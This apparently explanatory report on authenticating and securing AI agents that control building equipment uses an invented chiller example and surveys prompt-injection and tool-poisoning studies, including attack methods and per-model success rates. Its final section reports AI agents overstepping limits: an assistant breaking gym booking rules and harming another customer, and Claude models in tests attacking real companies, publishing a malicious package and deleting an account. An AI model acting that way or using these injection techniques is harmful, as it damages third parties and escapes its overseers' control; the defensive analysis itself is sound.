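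It is unclear whether an owner can limit an agent to chosen devices, though Google has finer controls for ordinary apps and household members. In *Home APIs enabling all developers to build for the home*, Google promises that users must explicitly grant apps access to their home and devices, and can revoke it in the Google Home app. CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* describes settings that limit a household member's access to device settings and to activity history, such as camera and lock logs. Children under 13 can join with basic abilities such as switching lights on and playing music. If Google applied similar settings to agents, an owner could let one manage the heating without giving it access to the cameras.

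Home MCP is separate from the Google Home Developer MCP Server, which helps programmers who build products for Google Home. The developer server searches documentation and retrieves diagnostics about faulty integrations, but it doesn't operate anyone's devices. For the diagnostics, Google requires a credential with a scope called "cloud-platform", a name that suggests access to much more than fault reports. The server also checks in real time which integrations the developer may see, so the broad scope alone doesn't reveal another company's data. The scope still matters because this check can't limit what the same credential gives access to elsewhere.

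### Should permissions change with the agent's trustworthiness?

The limits proposed for the chiller agent stay the same whatever it has just read. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes this as a basic weakness. Systems typically check an agent's identity once and give it a fixed set of privileges, but the agent's trustworthiness changes with the information it takes in. In the survey's example, permission to read email allows an agent both to summarise meeting notes and to extract password-reset links, and which it does may depend on the text it encounters.

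The researchers divide an agent's work into belief (what it takes to be true), intention (what it plans) and permission (what the system lets it do). They propose that the system score each action before allowing it:

*safety margin = (trust in the information × trust in the plan) ÷ risk of the action*

Above an upper threshold, the action goes ahead. Between the upper and lower thresholds, a person must confirm it. Below the lower threshold, the system refuses it and raises an alert.

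The numbers in this chiller example are invented. The thresholds are 1.0 and 1.5, and trust in the information and trust in the plan both start at 0.9, so their product is 0.81. The agent then reads a contractor's note from an unknown source, which lowers trust in the information to 0.5 and the product to 0.45.

| Operation | Risk | Before the note | After the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | 0.1 | 8.1: allow | 4.5: allow |
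| Change set-point | 0.4 | 2.0: allow | 1.1: ask a person |
| Update firmware | 0.9 | 0.9: refuse | 0.5: refuse |

After the agent reads the note, the rule still allows it to continue its diagnosis but no longer allows it to change the water temperature on its own. Even with perfect trust, a firmware update would score only 1.1, so a person would have to confirm it.

It is unclear how the system would arrive at a trust score of 0.5. Harmless and hostile notes are both text from outside. If the system lowers the score after every such note, people may face hundreds of confirmation requests a day and start approving them without reading. If it lowers the score only after suspicious notes, it has to recognise deception, which the agent's own model does unreliably. Attackers could also manipulate the score by writing text that looks trustworthy enough to keep it high.

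Shi and colleagues support their case against fixed permissions with a proof that no checker can examine any given agent in advance and always determine correctly whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. If such a checker existed, one could give it an agent instructed to ignore all outside input, simulate an arbitrary program, and perform the forbidden action only if that program finishes. The checker's verdict on the agent would then reveal whether the program ever finishes. No general method can determine this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem, so the checker can't exist.

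The proof is sound for an idealised agent with unlimited memory and time, but it establishes less than the researchers conclude from it. It concerns predicting what an agent will attempt. A platform that refuses firmware updates doesn't need to predict this, because it can check the name of the requested operation and reject the request. It would reject the forbidden action of the agent in the proof in the same way.

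The researchers also argue that checks based on the current context fail because a harmless-looking step can prepare for a harmful one. For example, an agent might list the files in a folder before deleting them. The same objection applies to their own scoring rule, at least when it judges one action at a time. Their proposal may reduce risk, but it can't offer the guarantee they find missing in other approaches.

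People can verify fixed limits. The chiller agent's full permissions are a table of 1,200 yes-or-no entries, plus a temperature range for each building. An engineer could test every entry in an afternoon with a simple script, and an owner could read the six lines that apply to one building. Nobody can test a trust score this way, because the number of possible notes, alarms and manuals is unlimited.

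A fixed rule, however, covers only the harms its author foresaw. If the permitted range ended at 9 °C, a misdirected agent could raise all 200 buildings to 9 °C on the hottest afternoon of the year, and every command would be within its permissions. A rule against changing more than ten buildings in an hour would slow the agent down, but someone would have to think of it first. The email example has the same problem, because a list of permitted operations can't distinguish reading emails to summarize them from reading them to steal information.

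Shi and colleagues are therefore right that fixed permissions leave a gap. They also judge that existing defences concentrate on what agents believe and intend, and neglect the permission check. It is unclear how much research supports that judgment, because the survey gives three different figures for the number of papers it covers (more than 200, 87 and 81).

The safest way to combine the two approaches is to let a trust score reduce an agent's permissions but never extend them. Fixed limits would cap what the chiller agent could do, and a low score would temporarily remove some of those permissions. If the score were wrongly low, the chiller might run at 7 °C overnight when 8 °C would have saved energy. If an attacker kept the score wrongly high, the fixed limits would still prevent the agent from accessing the firmware.

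## How does the partner system know who is asking?

A partner system identifies who is asking from the credential attached to each request, but many credentials contain very little information. To enforce permissions like those proposed for the chiller agent, the building-management platform must be able to identify which agent is calling, on whose behalf, and for which task. In the invented example, the manufacturer's energy-tuning agent might be calling on behalf of one customer's facilities manager, to adjust one building's water temperature tonight. With a weak credential, the platform can establish only that the caller has the manufacturer's password.

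Security engineers call the check on who is asking authentication, and the decision about what the caller may do authorization.

### What each method proves

| Method | Which agent? | On whose behalf? | For which task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | No, every holder looks the same | No | No |
| OAuth access token | Names the registered software | Names the user, if a user delegated access | Roughly, through its scope |
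| Token exchange that records both parties | Names the agent | Names the user | Roughly, through its scope |
| Token tied to a key | Adds proof that the caller holds the agent's key | Whatever the token states | Whatever the token states |
| OPC UA certificate | Identifies the connector or device | No, this needs a separate login | No |

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with every request. If the manufacturer used one key for everything, the platform couldn't tell the manufacturer's agent from a technician's script or a thief. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such keys do not prove identity and often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents. Their document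 is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and its authors work at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies.

An OAuth access token can carry more information. In the draft's design, one field names the agent and another names the user who delegated access. An agent can also obtain a token for itself, without a user. The platform would then know that the chiller manufacturer's agent was calling, but not whether anyone at the building had agreed to the call.

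Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another at an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, allows both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token names only the user, so if the agent changed the water temperature, the platform's log would show that the facilities manager did it. With delegation, the token names both the manager and the agent. According to Descope, which sells login software, a program that submits only the user's token gets impersonation, and adding a token for the agent makes delegation possible.

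Standards still differ on where to record the agent. Kasselman and colleagues put it in the field for the registered software, which works if every agent has its own registration. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes separate fields for the registration, the user and the acting agent. If a manufacturer ran a diagnosis agent and an energy agent under one registration, the platform would need the separate agent field to tell them apart.

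All of these tokens normally work for anyone who holds a copy. With a key-bound token, the agent's software must also sign each request with a private key that it keeps. The token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot produce the signatures. The best-known version for web requests is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). Key binding doesn't help if the thief controls the agent's own server, because the thief can then use the server to sign requests.

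The language model does not need any of these secrets because the software around it attaches the token. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to credentials, so that injected text cannot make it reveal them.

### One token, field by field

This invented token would let the chiller agent change one building's set-point at 02:00.

| Field | Value | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
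| Issuer | The platform operator's authorization server | An attacker sets up a server and issues their own tokens |
| Intended recipient | The platform's set-point interface | A dishonest weather service reuses a token that the agent sent to it |
| User | The facilities manager of Building 12 | Someone with no rights in the building gets the agent to act for them |
| Acting agent | The manufacturer's energy-tuning agent | Another agent borrows the manager's approval |
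| Building | Building 12 | A misled agent sends the change to one of the other 199 buildings |
| Set-point range | 6 °C to 9 °C | A misled agent asks for 15 °C |
| Expiry | 02:10, ten minutes after issue | A thief finds the token in a log the next day |

The issuer signs the whole token. If someone changed 9 °C to 15 °C, the signature would no longer match and the platform would reject the token.

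Each field helps only if the platform checks it. The user field, for example, stops an attack only if the platform looks up what that user may do. Without the lookup, a tenant with a login could get the agent to make a change that the tenant couldn't make directly, and the agent would become a confused deputy.

The issuer, recipient, user and expiry are standard fields, and token exchange adds one for the acting agent. The manufacturer and the platform operator would have to agree on how to specify the building and the range, since an ordinary OAuth scope is a short label such as "change set-point". Rich Authorization Requests, an extension mentioned in NIST's post, allows more detailed permissions and would suit these two fields.

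The agent makes 800 set-point changes a day, each needing its own token, and nobody is awake at 02:00 to approve one. The facilities manager would therefore approve the arrangement once, and the agent's software would exchange that approval for a new token before each change. The stored approval lasts much longer than a ten-minute token, so it is more valuable to a thief. The authorization server should require the agent's own credential at every exchange, so that a thief can't use a stolen approval without it.

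A thief who copies the token at 02:01 has nine minutes to use it before it expires, unless it is also bound to a key the thief doesn't have. A misled agent can still use the token to set the wrong temperature within the permitted range.

### A failed check at ServiceNow

In January 2026, the security firm AppOmni disclosed BodySnatcher, a flaw in the platform of ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to run IT support and other internal services. An outsider with no account could impersonate a user whose email address they knew. The attacker could then run the company's AI agents with that user's rights and, if the user was an administrator, have an agent create a new administrator account. ServiceNow had fixed the flaw in October 2025 for the customers it hosts.

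Two weak checks together caused the problem. An interface for outside chat services accepted a secret that was the same for every customer, so the platform could not use it to tell which software was calling. The platform then linked the caller to a user's account by email address alone, without requiring a password or a second factor. Anyone can type an email address, so it shows only whom the caller claims to represent.

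The AI agents made the flaw more useful to an attacker, who could request actions through a channel built for conversation, but they did not cause it. The chiller platform would have the same weakness if it accepted the same secret from every copy of the manufacturer's connector and took the facilities manager's name from the text of the request.

### Equipment that cannot check

Many machines can't read a token. Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979 that is still common in building equipment, has no authentication. A Modbus command contains the address of a device, a code for the operation, and the data, with no field for the sender. A controller that receives a valid command carries it out, whether the command came from the platform or from a laptop plugged into the building's network.

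The usual remedy is to put a gateway in front of the machine. The gateway checks the token, then sends a plain Modbus command to the chiller. It doesn't pass on any information about the agent, the user or the task, so its log is the only record of who asked. The building owner also has to make sure that nothing else on the network can reach the chiller, because anyone who bypasses the gateway can command the chiller without a credential. A newer version of Modbus uses certificates, but works only if the equipment at both ends supports it.

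In the OPC UA protocol, each program has a certificate, a signed file that ties its identity to a key, and an administrator decides which certificates the server trusts. A user can then log in separately over the same connection with a password, a certificate or a token. But servers can also allow anonymous users or connections with no security, so an owner can't tell how strong the check is just from knowing that a system uses OPC UA.

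If the manufacturer's connector used one OPC UA certificate for all 200 buildings, the platform could verify the connector but not identify the agent or customer behind a request. The certificate also covers only one connection along the request's path. Kasselman and colleagues point out that gateways and protocol translators often end one encrypted connection and open another, which breaks the link to the original caller. In such cases, they recommend signing the request itself so that proof of the caller's identity can pass through the intermediary. But a chiller that supports only Modbus could not check that signature.

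### What MCP requires and leaves open

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a server that accepts calls from anyone still conforms to the protocol. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules for servers that use authorization over the web. Programs that run on the same computer as the agent take their credentials from that computer's settings instead.

The agent's client first calls the server without a token, and the server rejects the call and returns the address of the authorization server. The client opens a browser page there, where a person logs in and approves the access. The authorization server then returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token and attaches that token to every later request.

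Some of the mandatory checks correspond to fields in the chiller token. The client must name the MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token meant for another service. The client must also create a secret at the start and present it when exchanging the authorization code for a token, so that nobody else can use an intercepted code. Short token lifetimes are recommended but not required.

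Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also describes a mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server gets the client to send it a code issued by a legitimate one. To prevent this, the client must compare the name of the server that answered with the name it recorded at the start. But authorization servers don't yet have to include their name. If a server omits it and hasn't advertised that it will include it, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a future version.

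In the chiller example, the rule with the largest effect is that the manufacturer's MCP server must not forward the agent's token to the building platform. It must get a separate token from the platform's own authorization server. This prevents a token for one service from giving access to another, but it also means that the platform doesn't automatically receive the names of the user and the agent. Unless the MCP server gets the new token through an exchange that preserves both names, the platform can identify only the manufacturer's server as the caller.

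An agent's token can also gain permissions over time. When a token's scope is too narrow for a call, the server can return the missing scopes, and the specification recommends that the client request a new token that includes both the old scopes and the new ones. A chiller agent that could only read alarms in the morning could have a token that also covers set-points and schedules by evening. This avoids repeated approvals, but it conflicts with the single-purpose token described above.

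Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six authorization changes in the July release, all of which apply familiar OAuth practices. The harder, unsolved problem is that MCP authorization, according to the roadmap that Model Context Protocol (2026) updated in November, "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", while callers are increasingly agents that act for someone who is not present or start sub-agents that should have less authority than they do. The maintainers plan to finish the DPoP specification and define a standard way for agents to identify themselves, but the roadmap is not a commitment, and their working group on agent identity was still forming in November.

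Many operators do not apply the existing rules. Zhou and colleagues tested 7,973 live MCP servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without authentication. All 119 OAuth servers they examined had at least one authentication flaw. These figures come from a summary in *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026). The figures don't measure how many of the open servers could do harm, since a server that only searches public documents has little need for a login.

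### What a signed agent card proves

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different makers assign tasks to one another. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what it can do and where to reach it. If the building platform had its own coordinating agent, that agent could read the chiller agent's card and ask the chiller agent to run a diagnosis.

The maker can sign the card. A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. The reader still needs a trustworthy way to learn that the key belongs to the chiller manufacturer, because an impostor can sign a false card with their own key. The signature also doesn't show that the agent is safe or that it can do what the card describes.

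A card identifies the agent that receives work. Because the card is a public file, pointing to the chiller manufacturer's card in a request does not prove who sent the request, and the caller still has to present a credential. ServiceNow's *Integrating external AI agents* (2025) reflects this separation by having an administrator set up one connection record for the card's address and another for the address where the agent carries out work.

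### What NIST and the IETF have done

Neither body has finished a standard for agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked basic questions, including what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. A fixed identity would make the chiller agent's actions easier to follow over a year, while a new one for each task would limit what an intruder could do with a stolen identity. A platform could get much of both benefits by keeping the agent's name fixed and issuing a new token for each task.

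The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of them, but its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still treats a draft project description as a future step. (The page now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the February paper wrote "AI".)

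The IETF's WIMSE working group, which develops ways to identify running software, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and continues it under a new name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change a great deal. None of the group's documents had become a published standard by about September 2026. WIMSE identifies the software that makes a call but not the user behind it, as API Evangelist explains. OAuth covers the user's side, where McGuinness's proposal is one person's draft.

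A platform operator doesn't have to wait for this work, because signed tokens, token exchange, key binding and certificates already exist. But there is no agreed way to combine them, so for now each manufacturer and platform operator has to negotiate the details.

### What agent frameworks provide

Dantuluri and Sundi examined how much of this protection developers get by default. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output, and asked whether the surrounding software would still limit the agent to the authority it was given. They derived eight requirements from four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent.

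They then assessed three popular toolkits for building agents and MCP's authorization specification. They tested LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Trace authority back to a person's approval | No | Partly |
| Narrow the authority at each hand-off | No | No |
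| Tie credentials to their holder | No | Partly |
| Use short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Make revocation take effect promptly | No | Partly |
| Keep a tamper-evident log | No | No |
| Check permissions outside the model | No | Partly |

The result for the three toolkits is believable, since none of them is presented as an authorization system. A developer who builds the chiller agent with one of them has to add every protection in the table.

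The MCP column is less reliable. Another table in the same paper rates MCP differently on three of the eight requirements, with no credit for replacing keys or for revocation and partial credit for the log. The "yes" for short-lived credentials is also generous, because the specification only recommends them. Both tables rate MCP as having no way to narrow authority at each hand-off, which matters most when one agent gives work to another.

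The researchers also built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each hand-off it issues a new token that is narrower, short-lived and tied to the receiving agent, and it checks that token on every call. They simulated 2,000 hand-offs in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with one shared credential, but an average of 1.5 with the broker, which covered exactly the task it had received. In the chiller example, the equivalent would be a drop from all 1,200 permissions to the two needed for a diagnosis.

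Issuing a token took about 5.4 millionths of a second on a laptop, so the 800 daily tokens in the chiller example would need about four thousandths of a second of computing. That is too little time to justify using broad, long-lived credentials instead. The work is in running the broker and agreeing on what each token should permit.

The broker also resisted 11 direct attacks and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. The forgery result is weak evidence of the broker's security, because any sound signature scheme would reject random forgeries. The one successful attack, in which the attacker had both the stolen token and the victim's identity credential, is more informative. Dantuluri and Sundi tested the broker without a live model and have not released it, and their company sells a product built on the same principles.

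### Who speaks, who authorizes and who acts

An agent may also receive a message stating that someone has approved an action. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models handle such messages. In its main example, an agent is told that a $100 expense claim has been approved and must decide whether to request payment. One agent may pass on the message, others may be authorized to sign the approval, and a payment tool makes the final check.

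Each task had two versions with identical messages. The approval was real in one and false in the other, and the agent could not tell which version it was in. In one experiment with 48 tasks, the researchers gave four models invalid proofs of approval and recorded what each model requested and what the tool carried out.

| Model | Requested the action | Tool carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
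| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column contains zeros because the tool was an ordinary program that rejected every invalid proof. The more important result is in the middle column, where two of the models requested the action about half the time. If a platform relied on the agent to judge approvals, its safety would therefore depend on which model the manufacturer was using at the time. After 257 refusals, the researchers gave the models the true state of the case, and the models chose a safe alternative every time.

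Evidence of identity made some models more willing to act without making them more accurate. One test with 24 tasks added a verified identity and a delegated approval to the message. When the approval was false, Claude chose to act 33 to 42 percentage points more often than with an unsigned message, and Nemotron 33 to 38 points more often. The increases were similar when the approval was real. In a separate test that showed only a verified identity, Claude and Llama didn't change their behaviour and Nemotron became less willing to act. These effects are too inconsistent for a platform to rely on.

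The path a message took made little difference as long as the wording stayed the same. None of the 27 comparisons showed a large effect, which the researchers defined as a change of at least 10 points. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, the results shifted by up to 33 points in one set of comparisons, and in different directions for different models. A signed approval should therefore reach the platform in its original form, not as an agent's summary.

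Zhu and colleagues also measured how many signers an attacker must compromise to get a false claim accepted. The number is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the rule requires two of three signers. In a test with Llama, false claims never got through below that number and always got through once the attacker reached it. This confirms that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence about models in general, because the entry test for the experiment had excluded more cautious ones. A stricter rule may also keep agents from acting on real approvals. In an earlier experiment with the two-of-three rule, Claude went ahead in only 0.8% of the cases where the approval was real.

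The platform could require both the manufacturer and the building owner to sign firmware. An attacker would then have to compromise both companies, as long as each keeps its own key. If the manufacturer stored the owner's key for convenience, an attacker could produce both signatures by breaking into the manufacturer alone.

All of these tasks were synthetic, so the percentages don't show how often real agents act on false approvals. With real agents too, a signature lets the platform verify that the facilities manager signed a message saying that Building 12 will be empty tonight, but not that the message is true.

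## How can an authorised agent be made to do harm?

Someone who can't log in to the building-management platform can still change a building's temperature by misleading the agent that can. In the invented chiller example, suppose this person adds a false note to a work order saying that Building 12 will be empty all week. The energy-tuning agent reads the note and raises the water temperature from 7 °C to 9 °C on a hot morning, which makes the office uncomfortably warm. The platform accepts the request because its own server issued the token, the agent is acting for the facilities manager, and 9 °C is within the permitted range. If the agent could also change schedules, it might switch the cooling off in response to the same note.

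The agent has become a confused deputy. Authentication and authorization don't check why it sent the command, and in this case the attacker supplied the reason. The facilities manager had approved the agent's work weeks earlier, but only in general terms.

### How other people's text reaches the agent

The chiller agent can't do its job without reading text that neither the manufacturer nor the platform operator wrote.

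| Text | Who can write it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm text | The installer, or anyone who can edit the controller's labels | When the alarm goes off |
| Device names | Installers and contractors | Whenever it lists a building's equipment |
| Logs | Anyone whose failed request the software records | During a diagnosis |
| Work orders | Contractors, building staff, sometimes tenants | When it checks a machine's history |

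A person can write text that the agent reads without having permission to change a set-point. Logs are the most open channel because a program that records failed logins may store whatever a stranger typed as the user name. The agent can also spread a planted claim by copying it into a new work order, where the next reader sees it under the manufacturer's name.

Database software deals with a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a customer's name can never run as a command. A language model, however, receives the manufacturer's instructions, the operator's request and the alarm text as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Markers show where each part begins, and the model learns in training to give some parts more weight than others. This is only a tendency, so an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it.

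Removing everything that resembles an instruction wouldn't work either, because the agent is supposed to act on what it reads. If a contractor writes "don't restart this chiller until I've replaced the valve", a good agent should follow that instruction.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that calendar invitations could make Google's Gemini assistant open windows, turn on lights and start a boiler. The researchers hid instructions in the title of a meeting invitation and sent it to the victim's calendar. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title and, as instructed, waited for the user's next routine reply before operating the device. The attacker needed the victim's email address but no technical access, although the victim's calendar settings determined whether a stranger's invitation appeared.

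Google had tried to prevent this kind of crossover in Gemini, which consisted of specialised agents under a coordinator. Only the coordinator could start another agent, and each agent kept its working text private. But agents still passed their output to the coordinator, and the output included the meeting title. The chiller manufacturer might similarly divide its agent into a reader with no permissions and an actor that never receives outside text. This would fail in the same way if the reader passed free text to the actor.

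The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, all on their own accounts. Some deleted appointments or streamed video of the user. The 73% in the paper's abstract is the share of analysed threats that the researchers rated as posing a high to critical risk, not the attacks' success rate.

The researchers informed Google in February 2025. Google responded with extra confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers that look for injected instructions, and said it had deployed them before the research became public. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. The assistant at the time used models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, so the study does not show that the attacks would work on today's Gemini. Google's changes protect only its own assistant, so another company's agent with access to the same house would need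 its own defences.

### False diagnoses in the logs

Machines produce most telemetry, which makes it look safer than a calendar. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, first released in August 2025, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested that assumption on agents that maintain computer systems. These agents read logs and measurements, diagnose faults and propose or carry out repairs, as the chiller agent would.

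The attacker in the study has no login and knows nothing about the agent. They send faulty requests to a public website, which logs the errors along with some of the attacker's text. The flood of errors triggers an alert that starts the agent. The planted text gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and suggests a repair that would weaken the system, such as reverting to a software version with a known security flaw.

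The researchers tested every combination of two agent designs, two OpenAI models, three applications and three harmful repairs five times, for 180 trials. The agents adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of all trials, 96% of those with GPT-4o and 84% of those with the newer GPT-4.1. The lowest rate for any application was 82%, in a hotel-booking system where the planted text could reach the agent only inside web addresses, which garbled it.

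The researchers then replaced the false diagnoses with ten conventional prompt injections, trying each three times on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None of these injected orders succeeded, although the same agent had accepted the false diagnoses. It identified the text as malicious in just over half of the attempts and ignored it in most of the others.

The agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing to a human reviewer by adding true details they had looked up, such as the exact version of the server software. A technician would likewise have less reason to question a harmful work order from the chiller agent if its details were correct.

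The results probably overstate the danger to a chiller. A public website accepts requests from anyone, while an outsider has fewer ways to put text into a cooling system's logs. The agents came from a research test suite, AIOpsLab, and no vendor had hardened them. Both models are now old, and the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 suggests that later ones would do better. But the weakness remains. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a review from November 2026, still describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

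### Poisoned product knowledge

A false entry in a manual misleads the agent about every chiller of that model, not just about one fault as a false log entry would. Suppose someone changes the highest safe water temperature in the manufacturer's stored manual from 9 °C to 14 °C. A detector that looks for injected instructions will miss the change because the altered page contains no instruction. The agent still follows its orders, including the order to stay within safe limits, but it now treats 14 °C as safe. If a supervisor asks it to double-check, it consults the same page and gives the same answer.

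A separate limit on the platform would stop the command, provided that the platform operator had not copied the limit from the same manual.

An attacker could also mislead an authorised agent by editing the plain-language driver tags in Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard. The driver uses these tags to build a reference file that, according to Anthropic, gives the agent "everything it needs to know to operate the device". Anyone who can edit a tag can therefore change what the agent treats as safe. They may also be able to change the safety limit itself, depending on how the driver derives it. Anthropic does not discuss altered tags in its announcement.

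Tool descriptions are product knowledge too. A poisoned description enters the model's context when the agent's software registers the tool, before any task begins (*MCP-ITP*, 2026). It can influence how the agent uses other tools even if the agent never calls the poisoned one. An audit gives limited protection because MCP does not tie a description to a fixed version. A server that passed inspection can later supply different text (*MCPThreatHive*, 2026).

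The table compares a single injected message with three kinds of poisoned knowledge. It assumes that the chillers use driver tags.

| What the attacker alters | When it affects the agent | How long it lasts | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note in one work order | When the agent retrieves that order | Until the order drops out of the agent's searches | 1 |
| A tag on one chiller's driver | Whenever the agent operates that chiller | Until someone corrects the tag | 1 |
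| A tool description on the manufacturer's server | In every task that loads the tool | Until someone restores the text and agents refresh their copies | Up to 40 |
| The manual for one chiller model | Whenever the agent looks up that model | Until someone corrects the manual and every copy | Every owner of that model, up to 40 |

The calendar attack belongs in the first row. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the hidden instructions took effect only when the user asked about calendar events, and even then not reliably. Gemini's saved memory is an intermediate case. Nassi and colleagues describe how an injection can plant a false entry that persists across conversations, but the entry affects only one user.

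Poisoned knowledge, such as a false entry in the manufacturer's manual, is harder to plant than a malicious note on a work order. Almost anyone can write on a work order, but altering the manual takes an insider, an intruder in the manufacturer's document store or a compromised supplier. The manufacturer controls those routes and can review each change to the manual, which it can't do for every note in 200 buildings. But engineers who correct a poisoned manual also have to find the set-points, schedules and work orders that the agent based on it.

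### Tests of poisoned tool descriptions

Researchers have tested poisoned tool descriptions more thoroughly than altered manuals. In the broadest recent test, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), each agent had two MCP servers, one with ordinary tools for files and web requests and one whose tools carried poisoned text. A user then made a harmless request. In most cases the poisoned text was meant to make the agent send a planted secret to the attacker.

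Researchers ran 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 agent frameworks between 22 and 24 July 2026. Excluding errors and unsupported combinations, the attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, meaning that the agent issued a call that served the attack. A secret reached the researchers' server in only 12% of these successes, partly because many of the tools the agents called were dummies that sent nothing.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
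|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The figure for Fable 5 excludes trials in which the provider's content filter stopped the exchange before the model answered. Counting all of those trials as successes would raise it to 13.5%, but that worst case is unlikely.

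The choice of framework mattered much less than the choice of model. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the 12 frameworks, and none of the 12 inspected tool descriptions for hostile text. If the chiller manufacturer replaced Fable 5 with Nova Pro to save money, the attack success rate in this test would rise about a hundredfold, and the building owners might never hear of the change.

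Only ten attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, but in four of them the model identified the text as a prompt injection and still carried out the request. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists hidden characters as a way to conceal instructions from human reviewers, but they failed in all 209 trials. Plain sentences worked much better, and attacks written in Chinese or German as compliance requirements succeeded 66% of the time.

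The July results don't support a general rule that more capable models are easier to exploit. Anthropic's newer models resisted far better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli think the difference lies in how much each company invests in safety training, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. An earlier benchmark, MCPTox, used 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit, according to the summary in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026).

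They also sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all five. The researchers conclude that nobody at any layer of the software accepts responsibility for the problem. For the chiller agent, this means the manufacturer can't assume its framework supplier checks the descriptions.

The low rates for the best models suggest that they resist crude attacks. Sending a secret file to an unknown address is suspicious whatever reason the description gives, and a well-trained model can learn to refuse. But when a description gives the wrong safe range for a set-point, the model isn't asked to do anything suspicious. In the telemetry study, conventional injections failed every time, while false diagnoses usually succeeded. Fable 5's 0.4% rate is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a false manual.

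### When nobody is attacking

An agent can also do harm without an attacker, for example by misunderstanding the physical world. Anthropic reports that in an early trial of the Model Hardware Standard at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated errors caused by foaming samples as software bugs until the researchers corrected it.

In other cases an agent pursues its task past the limits its user had in mind. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer, who had no connection with the assistant, from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), cites the case as an example of the risk that an agent achieves its goal through a loophole its user never approved. Similarly, the chiller agent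 could satisfy one tenant's request at the expense of other tenants.

The most serious cases came from Anthropic's safety tests. Between July and September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which required them to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the practice environment to the internet. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models could attack.

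- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company in four separate runs, and in one of them it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database.
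- An internal research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into at least one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the exercise. A fault in the test software prevented this, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine.

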